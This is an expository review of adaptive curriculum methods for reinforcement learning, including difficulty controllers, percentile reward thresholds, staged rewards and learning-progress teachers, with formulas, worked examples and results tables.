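Most collections of mathematics problems can't generate a new problem at a chosen level. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, gave every problem a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of attempts on which a separate model failed. Their method, AdaRFT, keeps a target difficulty T and trains on the problems with scores closest to it. After each batch, with an average success rate R, it sets

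new T = T + η × tanh(α × (R − β)),

and keeps the result within the range of the scores. Here β is the target success rate, η sets the size of the steps and α the sensitivity. The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 or −1, so a very good or bad batch can't move T without limit. When R equals β, T stays where it is.

With their settings (η = 50, α = 2, β = 0.5), a success rate of 60% raises T by about 10 points, and a success rate of 100% raises it by 38. When R is near β, T changes by roughly 100 × (R − β). A learner as able as the scoring model would solve a fraction 1 − T/100 of the problems at difficulty T, so the rule would correct a small error in one step. If a learner's success rate fell more than twice as steeply with difficulty than this, each correction would overshoot by more than the original error, and T would oscillate.

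Shi and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train two models on three sets of 10,000 problems, one mostly hard, one mostly easy and one balanced. In all six combinations, AdaRFT outperformed both plain PPO and a schedule that raised the difficulty at a constant pace. Its lead over plain PPO was 0.7 to 3.9 points, averaged over six benchmarks. Plain PPO needed 27% to 72% more steps to reach the accuracy that AdaRFT had partway through the run. The gains were smallest on the mostly easy set. Each result comes from a single run, so the consistency across combinations is stronger evidence than any one difference.

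They also tried target success rates of 20%, 50% and 80% on one model, and 50% did best. Those targets are far apart, so the result doesn't conflict with the earlier finding on GSM8K that a band slightly harder than the middle worked best.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCuRL*, tried to prevent forgetting by adding problems without removing any. They sorted the problems by difficulty into three or four equal groups, called buckets, and began with the easiest. A competence score c starts at zero and changes after every 512 results from the newest bucket:

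new c = c + (r − 0.5) × max(1 − c, 0.5),

where r is the average reward over those results. With four buckets, the second opens when c reaches 0.25, the third at 0.5 and the fourth at 0.75. A model that succeeds 70% of the time on the first bucket opens the second after two updates. At 55% it needs six, and below 50% the score falls. Old buckets stay open throughout.

The table gives average scores on mathematical benchmarks. The VL models take images as well as text.

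| Model | GRPO | Fixed easy-to-hard order | AdaCuRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40.64 | 41.24 | 43.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.72 | 48.14 | 49.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.87 | 30.22 | 32.32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.63 | 40.46 | 44.16 |

Keeping the old buckets seems to account for much of the advantage over a fixed order. When Li, Huang and colleagues trained only on the newest bucket, the 3B model's score fell to 41.74 and the 1.5B model's to 31.12, both less than a point above the fixed order. They also found that when the 3B model returned to a problem, its average reward on that problem had dropped in 1,048 of 5,528 cases. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because an average over a few answers often drops by chance.

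### Rewriting tasks that leave the band

A curriculum can also rewrite a task that has become too easy or too hard. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite any task on which the learner's success rate rises above 80% or falls below 20%, based on a summary of the learner's mistakes. The system then tests the learner on the new version. A harder version replaces the original only if the success rate drops but stays above 20%, and an easier version only if the rate rises but stays below 80%.

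For text-based games and computer-use tasks, the system estimated each rate from only eight attempts, so a task with a true success rate of 70% would appear to be above the band about a quarter of the time. The acceptance test checks only that the verifier's success rate moved in the right direction, not that the new task is sensible. For computer-use tasks, a new objective needs a new verifier, so the researchers prepared alternative versions with verifiers for 47 of the 230 training tasks in advance. They could otherwise adjust the difficulty by adding or removing hints.

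Wang and colleagues found that adding the rewriting to an otherwise identical system improved results in every setting, though some of the gains amount to only a few tasks. In AlfWorld, a text-based game, success rose from 55.6% to 60.2% on familiar kinds of task and from 61.8% to 63.6% on unfamiliar ones. On computer-use tasks from categories outside the training set, success rose from 20.0% to 21.3%, or about two more tasks out of 139. Gains on three programming benchmarks ranged from 0.8 to 3.2 points.

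### The cost of measuring difficulty

AdaRFT's savings exclude the compute used to score the problems. Shi and colleagues used 128 attempts per problem, or 1.28 million for a set of 10,000. Training ran for about 100 steps of 1,024 problems each. If each step made one attempt per problem, scoring took about twelve times as many attempts as training. AdaRFT reduces total compute only if the same scores are used for many training runs or were already needed for another purpose.

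Fewer than 128 attempts may be enough to score a problem. Shi and colleagues report that scores from 64 attempts fell within five points of the full 128-attempt score over 90% of the time, and scores from 40 attempts did so about 80% of the time. This comparison overstates the accuracy of the smaller samples, since they were part of the same 128 attempts. AdaCuRL saved effort by first making five attempts at each of about 100,000 problems, using the results to choose 10,000, and then making 100 attempts at each of those. Depending on the group, only 53% to 72% of the problems belonged where the first pass had put them.

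A curriculum can reuse the results that training already produces. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes SPO, a method that keeps a running estimate of the success rate on each question and uses it to choose what to practise. This requires no separate scoring pass, but it provides no information about a question until the model has tried it.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to estimate a task's difficulty without any attempts at it. They first calculated how hard 5,230 tasks were for a wide range of AI agents, using the agents' results on 17 benchmarks that included programming, web navigation and mathematics. They then had a language model write out its reasoning about each task's description, and measured several smaller models' uncertainty about each successive piece of that text. A statistical model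 combined this uncertainty with other features of the text to predict the task's difficulty.

The correlation between predicted and actual rankings within a benchmark was 0.399 when the statistical model had been trained on other tasks in that benchmark, and 0.225 when it had not been trained on that benchmark. (A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.) Using only the length of the description gave a correlation of about 0.1. The paper estimates that prediction takes a twenty-fifth of the text processing needed to run ten attempts per task.

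Krsteski and Meyer also showed that a common measure of such predictions can mislead. It gives the probability that a successful attempt has a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one. Giving every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, against 0.937 for difficulties calculated from actual results, because stronger agents succeed more often whatever the task. Large prediction errors may help reveal problems with tasks, but the evidence is two examples, too few to establish a reliable test. One programming task that proved much harder than predicted had information missing from its description, and the answer to another that proved easier was suspected to have leaked into training data.

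Even weak predictions of difficulty may be enough to order a curriculum. When Shi and colleagues replaced their measured difficulty scores with ratings from GPT-4o, whose correlation with success rates was only −0.32, AdaRFT still beat plain PPO, though by a smaller margin. The controller adjusts T using the learner's results, so the ratings only have to rank the problems roughly correctly.

### When one scale is not enough

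Sometimes no single order of difficulty suits every learner. Krsteski and Meyer calculated difficulty with a model in which the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, so every agent must find the same tasks hardest. Real learners, however, have different strengths. In AdaCuRL's tests, the 3B model did worse when difficulty was based on a stronger model's results than when it was based on its own. Human ratings also only partly predict which problems a model will find hard. The model that Shi and colleagues used for scoring solved 86.0% of competition problems at the lowest human-assigned level and 52.7% at the highest, but the correlation between level and success rate across individual problems was only −0.34.

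A single controller also relies on an average success rate, and the results with PCL showed that this average can be near 50% even when many questions are too easy or too hard. If a learner finds the geometry problems at some level too easy and the algebra problems too hard, the controller may not change the level.

RLVE avoids this by giving each kind of problem its own difficulty scale and controller, much as OpenAI's algorithm kept a separate record for each end of each range. But each controller then gets fewer results. If 200 attempts are split equally among ten topics, each controller gets 20, and the standard error at a 50% success rate rises from 3.5 percentage points to 11.

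## Success thresholds that rise with the learner's results

The controllers in the last section hold the success rate steady by changing the task. A curriculum can also do this by keeping the task fixed and adjusting the success threshold, the score an attempt must reach to earn a reward. For example, a curriculum could score each reach of a robot arm and reward it only if it beats three quarters of the arm's recent scores. A beginner and an expert would then both succeed about a quarter of the time, and nobody would have to decide beforehand what a good score is. But this rule trains the arm to beat the threshold as often as possible, and the behaviour that does so doesn't always have the highest average score.

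### Percentile schedules in animal training

An animal gets no food if its trainer raises the standard too fast, and learns very little if the trainer raises it too slowly. *Percentile Reinforcement* (Platt, 1973) described schedules that control both how strict the standard is and how often the animal meets it.

The trainer compares each response with the last m responses. If the animal's behaviour is not changing, the next response is equally likely to fall into any of the m + 1 gaps that those values leave on the scale, from below the lowest to above the highest. To reward a fraction w of responses, the trainer requires the next one to beat at least

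k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

of the last m. With m = 9 and w = 0.3, k is 7. A response that beats at least seven of the last nine falls into one of the top three gaps out of ten, so it has a 30% chance of earning food. As the animal improves, its weaker responses drop out of the record and the bar rises.

*Operant conditioning of behavioral variability using a percentile reinforcement schedule* (Machado, 1989) applies the same idea to variety. Pigeons pecked sequences of four pecks across two keys, and a sequence could earn food only if it differed from each of the last N. The schedule kept adjusting N to hold the chance of meeting this requirement constant.

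In *Response acquisition*, Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993) trained 30 rats with a percentile schedule. On each trial, a rat could press the left lever any number of times before pressing the right lever to end the trial. At first, a random third of trials produced food, and the rats averaged about three left presses. The researchers then set a target of 12 left presses. They looked at the last 24 trials, picked out those with counts on the same side of the target as the current one, and gave food if the current count was closer to 12 than about two thirds of them. The average rose to just over ten presses in about 20 sessions.

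The extra presses didn't earn the rats more food. The chance of food per trial stayed at about a third, so each press earned less, and because longer runs took more time, most rats also got less food per minute. A run that equalled the threshold earned food a third of the time, so a rat that always pressed once would have eaten as often per trial for much less work. Yet 29 of the 30 rats finished near the target of 12 presses. The other rat also reached the target, but later drifted back to short runs and recovered its old rate of food. At each stage the rewarded runs were slightly closer to 12 presses than the rat's average run, which seems to have been enough to move the average. Reinforcement learning algorithms also compare recent attempts, so the same effect may occur in them.

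Choosing m means trading noise against delay, as in controllers that change the task. Galbicka and colleagues kept a record of the last 24 runs, so they could set the threshold in steps of about four percentiles, and new runs replaced the whole record about four times in each session of 100 trials.

A percentile schedule can only select from behaviour that already occurs. Rats whose runs varied more before training tended to get halfway to the target sooner (correlation about −0.5), but this did not hold consistently for stricter criteria. One rat made almost identical short runs for about 15 sessions before it began to change.

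In *Shaping in the 21st century*, Galbicka recommended percentile schedules outside the laboratory because their explicit rule adapts to each learner while keeping the standard consistent across trainers. In *Improving social gaze behavior in fragile X syndrome*, Gannon, Britton and colleagues (2018) used one to teach eye contact to 20 boys with this inherited intellectual disability. To qualify for a reward, a boy had to hold his gaze longer than he had in about half of his last ten attempts. Six of the ten boys assigned to 320 training trials improved significantly, compared with three of the ten assigned to 160.

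The study compared amounts of training, so it doesn't show that a moving threshold worked better than a fixed one. Gannon and colleagues also had the impression that the boys who started with the best eye contact tired quickly, and that some gave up. One possible reason is that under a percentile threshold, a good performer succeeds no more often than a poor one.

### Tolerances that tighten with progress

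In a reaching task, the success threshold is the tolerance. Fournier and colleagues trained a two-joint arm with a curriculum that chose among tolerances from 0.02 to 0.05 based on how fast the arm's success rate at each one had recently changed. The curriculum raised this rate of change to the fourth power, so a tolerance at which the success rate was changing twice as fast got 16 times as much practice.

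The curriculum had no preset order, but for about the first 150,000 steps it mostly selected loose tolerances, because the arm was improving fastest on them. Once the arm had mastered these, its progress levelled off and the curriculum moved to strict tolerances. By the end it selected almost nothing but 0.02. A falling success rate also counts as change, so the curriculum returns to a tolerance when the arm starts to get worse at it. Fournier and colleagues did not compare this method with a fixed loose-to-strict order, so it is unclear how much adapting to the arm's results helped.

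A success threshold that gradually tightens a tolerance stops moving when it reaches the precision the designer wanted. The last stage of training therefore rewards the target task, whatever habits the looser tolerances encouraged. A percentile threshold has no fixed end point because it always depends on the learner's own recent scores.

### Ranked Reward

Programs that learn board games by playing against themselves always have an opponent of their own strength. *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) aims to bring the same benefit to single-player problems by using the learner's recent scores as the opponent. The task was to pack a set of items into the smallest possible box. The score was the size of an ideal box divided by the size of the learner's box, so a perfect packing scored 1.

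The algorithm kept the last 250 scores and set the threshold at a chosen percentile of them. A packing earned +1 if it scored above the threshold and −1 if it scored below. A perfect packing always earned +1, but any other packing that tied the threshold earned +1 or −1 with equal probability. Laterre and colleagues randomized the reward for ties because a learner that earned +1 for every tie could keep collecting rewards without improving.

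The networks trained on packing problems with ten items, in two and three dimensions, with thresholds at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. During training, a tree search tried 300 continuations before every move. All three thresholds gave better training results than the raw score, and the 75th percentile gave the best. Part of the reason may be that in two dimensions the best imperfect packing scored 0.96. The raw score barely distinguished it from a perfect packing, but ranking can turn that small gap into the difference between −1 and +1.

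The order changed when the networks were tested without the search. The table gives average scores on new problems, whose items also had a larger total size.

| Reward in training | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| Bar at 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| Bar at 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
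| Bar at 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

In three dimensions, every threshold did much better than the raw score. In two dimensions, the differences were small, and the threshold that had done best in training did worse than the raw score. Setting the threshold at the median was the best or nearly the best choice throughout.

With search enabled, the network trained at the 75th percentile also outperformed a hand-written packing rule. A commercial solver found the best packings for ten items, but with more items and a five-minute limit it sometimes had difficulty finding any valid packing.

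The threshold compares scores from different problems, so a high score may reflect easy problems rather than skill. Laterre and colleagues had the learner play each problem several times, but this did not help, probably because their problems were all about equally hard. GRPO avoids this by comparing answers to the same question.

### Beating the bar and scoring well on average

Suppose an attempt earns 1 if it scores above a threshold c and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the probability of scoring above c, so training maximizes that probability, regardless of how far above or below c the scores lie. If the learner's options differ only in their average score, the option with the highest average is also the most likely to exceed any threshold. If they also differ in spread, a high threshold can favour an option with a lower average but a wider spread.

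For example, a learner might have two actions. The safe action gives a reward drawn uniformly from between 9 and 11, so it averages 10. The risky action gives a reward of 20 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 6. At first, the learner almost always chooses the safe action.

If the threshold is the median of recent scores, about 10, safe play passes 50% of the time and risky play 30%, so training favours safe play. If the threshold is the 75th percentile, about 10.5, safe play passes only 25% of the time, while risky play still passes 30%. Training then drifts towards risky play, even though its average score is lower.

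The drift continues as risky play becomes more common. Let q be the share of attempts that are risky. A fraction 0.3q of all scores are then 20s, which take up part of the 25% of scores that can pass. Safe attempts supply the rest, so each passes with probability

(0.25 − 0.3q)/(1 − q),

which falls as q grows.

| Share of risky attempts | Bar (75th percentile) | Safe action passes | Risky action passes | Average pay |
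|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 | 25% | 30% | 10.0 |
| 25% | 10.53 | 23% | 30% | 9.0 |
| 50% | 10.6 | 20% | 30% | 8.0 |
| 80% | 10.9 | 5% | 30% | 6.8 |
| 90% | 20 | 0% | depends on the tie rule | 6.4 |

The bar rises while the average pay falls, so a designer who watched only the bar would think the learner was improving.

Once the risky share passes five sixths, more than a quarter of all scores are 20 and the bar jumps to 20. No score can beat it, so what happens next depends on how the curriculum treats ties:

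- If a tie counts as a failure, every attempt fails. The learner has nothing to compare and stays where it is, with an average pay of about 6.7.
- If a tie counts as a success, risky play passes 30% of the time and safe play never does. The learner goes on until it plays only the risky action and averages 6.
- If a coin flip decides, risky play passes 15% of the time and safe play still never does, so the learner ends up in the same place.

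Ranked Reward's exception for perfect scores would have the same effect as counting ties as successes, if 20 is known to be the maximum. The coin flip that keeps the learner improving in bin packing would here keep it moving in the wrong direction. (Even the strict rule may not stop the drift exactly at five sixths. With a record of only 250 scores, the share of 20s will sometimes fall below a quarter by chance, which brings the bar back to about 11 and lets risky play win again for a while.)

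When the success threshold is the median result, the learner usually corrects itself. If it chooses the two actions equally often, safe play passes 70% of the time and risky play 30%. If more than about 71% of attempts are risky, the median drops to 0 and safe play always passes. But if ties also count as successes, risky play always passes too, and the learner is stuck.

The two-dimensional packing results may be a mild case of this. The network trained at the 75th percentile had the lowest average score on ten items and the widest spread (0.064, against 0.030 for the network trained on the raw score). This would be expected if training had increased the chance of excellent packings at the expense of more bad ones. Laterre and colleagues did not test this explanation, and unstable training would produce a similar pattern.

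### Copying the best attempts

Some methods train the learner to imitate only the results that meet the threshold. The cross-entropy method, an older search method, draws a batch of candidates from a probability distribution and keeps the top fraction. It then refits the distribution to those and draws again. The threshold is the score of the worst candidate it keeps, so it rises as the batches improve.

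If a share q of a very large batch of safe and risky actions is risky, and the method keeps the top quarter, the risky share of what it keeps is 0.3q/0.25, or 1.2q. A risky share of 1% grows by a fifth every round, passing 79% after 24 rounds and reaching 100% after 26. If the method keeps the top half instead, the risky share shrinks by 40% per round and soon disappears.

Reinforced self-training (ReST) trains a language model on its own high-scoring answers, using a threshold that rises. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a second model scores them, and the first model trains on those above the threshold. It can then train again on the same answers with a higher threshold before writing new ones.

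If half the attempts in a pool are safe and half are risky, a threshold just below 9 removes only the attempts that scored zero, which reduces the risky share from 50% to 23%. A threshold of 12 leaves only risky attempts that happened to pay off. The early filtering steps improve the average, but the last one lowers it.

A rising threshold needs graded scores. *Beyond Human Data* describes a variant of ReST for problems with a right answer. It filters answers by pass or fail, so there is no higher threshold to move to. *ReST-RL* (2025) filters partial answers and has the model write new endings for those it keeps. The model learns from the scores of the new endings instead of imitating the old ones, so the filter affects where practice starts. ReST-RL did better than GRPO and *DAPO* on several programming benchmarks.

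For some purposes the best attempt really is all that counts. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, trained a network to write mathematical formulas that fit a set of data. A researcher who wants one good formula doesn't care how bad the others were. They therefore replaced the average score with

J = average of R over attempts with R ≥ R_ε,

where R is an attempt's score and R_ε is the score that only the top fraction ε of attempts reach. They call the resulting training rule a risk-seeking policy gradient. Their system recovered exact formulas more often than several established methods.

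Here, each attempt above the bar pushes the policy in proportion to how far it exceeds the bar, so the objective favors rare large wins even more than a pass-or-fail reward with the same bar does. With ε at one half, purely safe play scores 10.5 and purely risky play scores 12, because three-fifths of the top half of risky attempts score 20 and the rest score zero. Lowering the bar to the median therefore doesn't protect safe play here, although it did under pass-or-fail rewards.

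Whether this is a mistake depends on the target task. If the learner can try ten times and keep its best result, safe play yields about 10.8 on average. Risky play yields about 19.4, because it produces at least one 20 in 97% of cases. The risky action is then better, but a training rule that maximized the average score of single attempts would choose the safe one.

### Staged rewards and length budgets

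A curriculum can also change what the score includes. Designers usually want a robot to do its task smoothly and without wasting energy, but a robot that has not yet learned the task can save the most energy by standing still. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, therefore trained robots on the task alone first. The reward was

(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward,

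with w at zero in the first stage. In the second stage w rose to its intended value.

They tried several rules for when to begin the second stage. One switches when the task reward reaches a fixed level, which the designer has to choose separately for each task. Another fits a trend line to recent task rewards and switches when the line is flat, provided the reward is at least 1.5 times that of random behaviour. Without that condition, the rule could switch before the robot had started learning, because its rewards would be flat then too.

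On four simulated manipulation tasks with a final w of 0.25, robots trained in two stages succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% for robots trained on the full reward from the start. For a mobile robot that had to reach a goal without hitting anything, two-stage training raised the success rate from 52.4% to 65.8%. These figures are averages over only three random seeds, but the first gap is very large.

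In some environments the two-stage robots earned a lower full reward. Freitag and colleagues report that this mostly happened where the task reward was low and a robot could earn reward from the behaviour terms without learning the task. A robot with a lower full reward could therefore behave more as the designers wanted.

They also found that reusing old attempts was critical for stable training. The system stored the two parts of the reward separately and recalculated the total whenever w changed. Ranked Reward instead stored each game with the label it received when it was played. Because it trained on the last 500 games and added 50 per round, some labels were based on a threshold up to ten rounds old.

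A designer could shorten a language model's reasoning in a similar way, by tightening a length budget and counting a correct answer as a success only if it stays within the budget. Suppose the model has a careful method that is right 90% of the time and takes between 800 and 1,200 words, with every length equally likely. It also has a quick method that is right 50% of the time and never takes more than 300 words. With a budget of 1,200 words, the careful method succeeds 90% of the time. At 1,000 words it succeeds only 45% of the time, because half of its answers are too long. Once the budget drops below about 1,020 words, the quick method succeeds more often, so training would switch to it and accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%. That is the right result if the budget will also apply when the model is used, but a bad one if the designer only wanted to trim unnecessary words.

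### Keeping the bar from favouring a worse action

The simplest remedy is to set the bar at a lower percentile. In the example with two actions, risky play passes 30% of the time against any bar between 0 and 20, so safe play is favoured whenever the bar is below the 70th percentile. But a designer who doesn't know the payoffs can't calculate this limit, and a low bar can also favour safe play when risky play is better. If the risky action's big win paid 40 instead of 20, risky play would average 12 and be the better choice, but the median bar would still favour safe play by 50% to 30%, because the size of a win doesn't affect whether it passes.

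In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) avoided choosing a percentile by making the reward equal to the fraction of recent outcomes that an attempt beats. They wanted a game-playing program to win quickly, but didn't want to have to decide how much a faster win was worth. They tested this on a small game with two chess kings on a three-by-nine board. The program started slowly because it had no past games to rank, but it learned to play perfectly. Programs rewarded only according to whether they won or lost still played imperfectly at the end of training.

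When most attempts are safe, this reward averages about 0.5 for safe play and 0.3 for risky play. If ties count half, the gap stays at 0.2 for any mix of safe and risky attempts, so the drift never starts. But ranks also ignore how far apart the scores are, so the rule would still favor safe play if a risky win scored 40.

Subtracting the recent average from the raw score gets both cases right. The average moves as the learner improves, but it is the same for both actions, so it doesn't change which one scores higher. GRPO does this when its rewards are graded scores, at least in large groups. However, small differences between high scores can have too little effect, as happened with packings that scored 0.96 and 1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps when all the scores are close together, but a single very bad score in the group can make the differences between good ones small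 again.

A designer can also use a percentile bar early on, when it provides a steady signal, and finish training on the true reward. This works only if the learner still sometimes tries the better action. If 5% of attempts are still safe, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one safe attempt, which usually stands out because it scores around 10 while most others score zero. If only one attempt in a thousand is safe, fewer than 1% of groups contain one, and the final phase may end before the learner recovers. The designer therefore has to switch early or maintain some exploration until the switch. For a different problem, Schmidt and colleagues suggest the opposite order, starting with an ordinary reward so that the program has some finished games to rank.

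## Teachers that choose tasks by measured progress

Designers who use success thresholds or difficulty levels assume that they can arrange practice along a single scale, but many sets of tasks have no obvious order. For example, it may be unclear whether a learner should first practise mazes with lava or mazes with walls. A teacher, meaning any rule that picks the next task, can choose the tasks on which the learner's scores are changing. Researchers call this change learning progress. Fournier and colleagues' curriculum already used it to choose among four tolerances.

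### Choosing tasks as a bandit problem

A teacher can treat the choice of task as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide coins between finding out which of several slot machines pays best and playing that machine. Each task corresponds to a machine, and the payout is the change in the learner's score since it last practised that task. The payouts change over time because the learner's score on a task stops rising once the learner has mastered it.

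Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, keep a running average Q of the payouts for each task. After the learner practises a task and its score changes by r,

new Q = α × r + (1 − α) × Q,

with α = 0.1 in their experiments. In one version, the teacher usually picks the task with the largest absolute value of Q, and one time in ten it picks at random.

They use the absolute value to catch forgetting. Suppose the learner is improving on task A, whose Q is 0.028, and has mastered task B, whose Q is 0. If the score on B falls from 0.95 to 0.80 and then to 0.65, its Q goes to −0.015 and then −0.0285. Its absolute value is now larger than A's, so the teacher goes back to B. (The teacher notices the fall only if it still picks B occasionally, which is one reason for the random choices.)

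A single change in score is a noisy measure. Another version, called Window, therefore keeps the last ten scores x on a task along with the times t at which the learner earned them. It fits a straight line to them and uses the slope as r:

slope = Σ(t − mean t)(x − mean x) / Σ(t − mean t)².

The teacher's rewards on a task add up to the task's final score minus its first, so a teacher that maximised its total reward would also maximise the sum of the final scores. But a bandit rule favours tasks with the highest immediate reward, without considering how practising them affects later learning. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning could in principle account for these later effects. According to *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Portelas, Romac and colleagues, 2020), researchers rarely try this because a teacher typically has a few tens of thousands of steps to learn and apply its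 rule, while reinforcement learning for robot control takes tens of millions or more.

Matiisen and colleagues first taught a network to add numbers of up to nine digits, with each task setting a maximum length. Teachers that used the absolute value of progress reached 99% accuracy sooner than both uniform sampling, which picks every task equally often, and the best hand-made curriculum. When the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and uniform sampling was competitive.

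The second test was a Minecraft maze with four rooms separated by lava and walls. A learner that practised only this maze made no progress. With four easier mazes added, uniform sampling led to slow progress, while the Window teacher did about as well as a carefully tuned manual curriculum. These results are averages over three runs. In the easiest maze, the learner could earn almost the full reward by moving backwards in circles. The researchers added a penalty for moving backwards, which usually fixed the problem, and left the runs that still failed out of the results.

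### Tasks that vary continuously

A separate record for each task is impossible when the tasks vary continuously. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, trained a simulated two-legged walker on tracks with stumps of varying height and spacing, and it never saw exactly the same track twice. Their teacher, ALP-GMM, measures absolute learning progress (ALP) by comparing each result with the result on the most similar earlier track:

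ALP = |new reward − old reward|.

After every 250 tracks, the teacher fits a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a set of two to ten overlapping bell-shaped distributions, to those tracks and their ALP values. Each distribution covers a region of similar tracks with similar progress. The teacher picks a distribution with probability proportional to its average ALP and draws a new track from it. One track in five is instead chosen completely at random, so that the teacher can discover progress in other regions.

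After 20 million steps, walkers taught by ALP-GMM had mastered 39.6% of the test tracks on average, compared with 18.2% for walkers trained on random tracks. Raising the maximum stump height from 3 to 5 added many impossible tracks and lowered these figures to 34.3% and 12.6%. The teacher made no difference for a larger four-legged walker, which mastered nearly every test track after training on random ones.

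Portelas and colleagues also hand-designed a curriculum that moved to harder tracks whenever the walker's recent average was high enough. It was the best method for a short-legged walker, for which most tracks were impossible. With the standard walker, it led at first but later fell behind ALP-GMM, because the walker ended up practising only the hardest tracks and forgot the easier ones.

### A task decided by a coin

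Suppose one task is to predict the toss of a fair coin. The success rate stays at 0.5 throughout training, so the task would always meet the target of a curriculum that selects for a 50% success rate. With eight attempts per question, a band from 0.375 to 0.625 would accept it 71% of the time, however long training continued. *DAPO*'s filter would discard it less than 1% of the time.

True learning progress on the coin task is zero, so a teacher that could measure progress exactly would drop it. Portelas and colleagues use this argument to favor choosing tasks by learning progress over choosing them by intermediate difficulty, which can keep a learner on goals where its success rate is moderate but not improving. More realistic examples of such goals include a question with an ambiguous answer key and a game level that can be won only with a lucky start.

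### How noise imitates progress

Real teachers have to estimate progress from a limited number of attempts. If a teacher compares two single coin predictions, one is right and the other wrong half the time, so the average absolute change is 0.5. For any task with a constant success rate p, it is

2p(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 0.5. A measure of absolute progress based on single pass-or-fail attempts therefore has the same bias towards medium difficulty that it was supposed to avoid. ALP-GMM compares single attempts, although its walkers earned graded rewards, for which the size of the error depends on how much the rewards vary.

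Larger samples reduce the noise in measured progress, but slowly. If each success rate comes from n attempts, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For the coin task, the average absolute difference is about 1/√(πn), so halving it takes four times as many attempts.

| Attempts per estimate | Average apparent progress on the coin task | Chance of an apparent change of 10 points or more |
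|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 50% |
| 10 | 18 points | 82% |
| 20 | 13 points | 64% |
| 50 | 8 points | 37% |
| 200 | 4 points | 5% |

Suppose the learner's true success rate on another task rises from 20% to 25% between two tests of 20 attempts each. The average absolute change in measured success on that task is about 11 points, compared with 13 for the coin, so the teacher would tend to choose the coin. With 200 attempts per test, the task correctly ranks above the coin, but only narrowly, at about 5.5 points to the coin's 4.

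The order in which the teacher averages and takes the absolute value also matters. Matiisen and colleagues average the changes first, so rises and falls cancel. With α = 0.1 and single coin predictions, the absolute value of Q averages only about 0.05. ALP-GMM takes the absolute value before averaging, so the noise never cancels, however many attempts a cloud contains. But ALP-GMM often compares attempts that are far apart, between which the learner may have improved a lot. Real progress from one attempt to the next is tiny, perhaps 0.001 for a learner that needs 1,000 attempts to master a task.

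Pappalardo and colleagues point out that past progress is zero on every task the learner has never solved, whether the learner is about to succeed or has no chance, so measured progress can't be used to choose among these tasks. Even an accurate measure describes an earlier version of the learner, and the next round of practice may bring less progress.

### Bandit teachers for language models

*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (SEC, 2025) and *DUMP* (2025) apply the bandit approach to language models, treating each category of questions, such as a subject or a difficulty level, as a slot machine. SEC keeps a running average of each category's payouts, much as Matiisen and colleagues did. *DUMP* also adds a bonus for rarely tried categories.

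SEC and *DUMP* use the average absolute advantage of the model's answers as the payout. The training algorithm calculates advantages anyway, so neither method needs extra tests. But the advantage reflects how much the answers to a question differ in reward, not whether the model is improving. Its average size peaks at a 50% success rate, as calculated earlier for GRPO. A category of questions about the outcomes of coin tosses would therefore have the highest possible payout throughout training, even though the model can't get better at answering them. SEC and *DUMP* choose tasks like a bandit, but they measure something closer to intermediate difficulty than to progress.

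### Forecasting what a choice will lead to

Pappalardo and colleagues worked out when it is best to practise the task with the fastest expected progress. Three conditions are sufficient together: every task matters equally, practising one task doesn't immediately affect performance on the others, and it doesn't change how much the learner can gain from later practice. The second and third rarely hold for a neural network that shares weights across tasks, and curricula are useful largely because these two conditions don't hold.

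They therefore added forecasts from a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Before training, the model judged for each ordered pair of their 256 Craftax goals whether learning the first would help with the second. It did this five times, and the share of "yes" judgments became the strength of the link. The teacher then gave each goal a score of

√|measured progress| × (importance + estimated benefit to other goals),

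where the benefit includes links through one intermediate goal and excludes goals the learner has already mastered. The language model also named up to three goals that would show the learner was ready to start on each new one, and the teacher used these to allocate a tenth of the practice.

In the first experiment, only one target goal counted, and the other 255 were available for practice. The table gives success rates after about 1.5 billion steps, averaged over five runs.

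| Target goal | Practice on the target only | Progress only | Progress with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth goal, defeating a skeleton, the two progress-based methods ended up about equal, but the learner reached 50% success sooner with forecasts. In the best run on the wood goal, the teacher assigned smaller amounts while success at collecting 64 was still zero, then moved to 64 as the learner became reliable at the smaller amounts.

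This comparison puts the progress-only teacher at a disadvantage. It multiplied progress by importance, and every goal except the target had an importance of zero, so it had no basis for preferring one practice goal to another until the learner made progress on the target. Pappalardo and colleagues also kept only targets on which at least one method had some success in a first run, and included those runs in the results. Shuffling the goals in the network of forecast links removed only part of the benefit. In the successful dungeon and furnace runs, the shuffled links still happened to favour useful preparatory goals.

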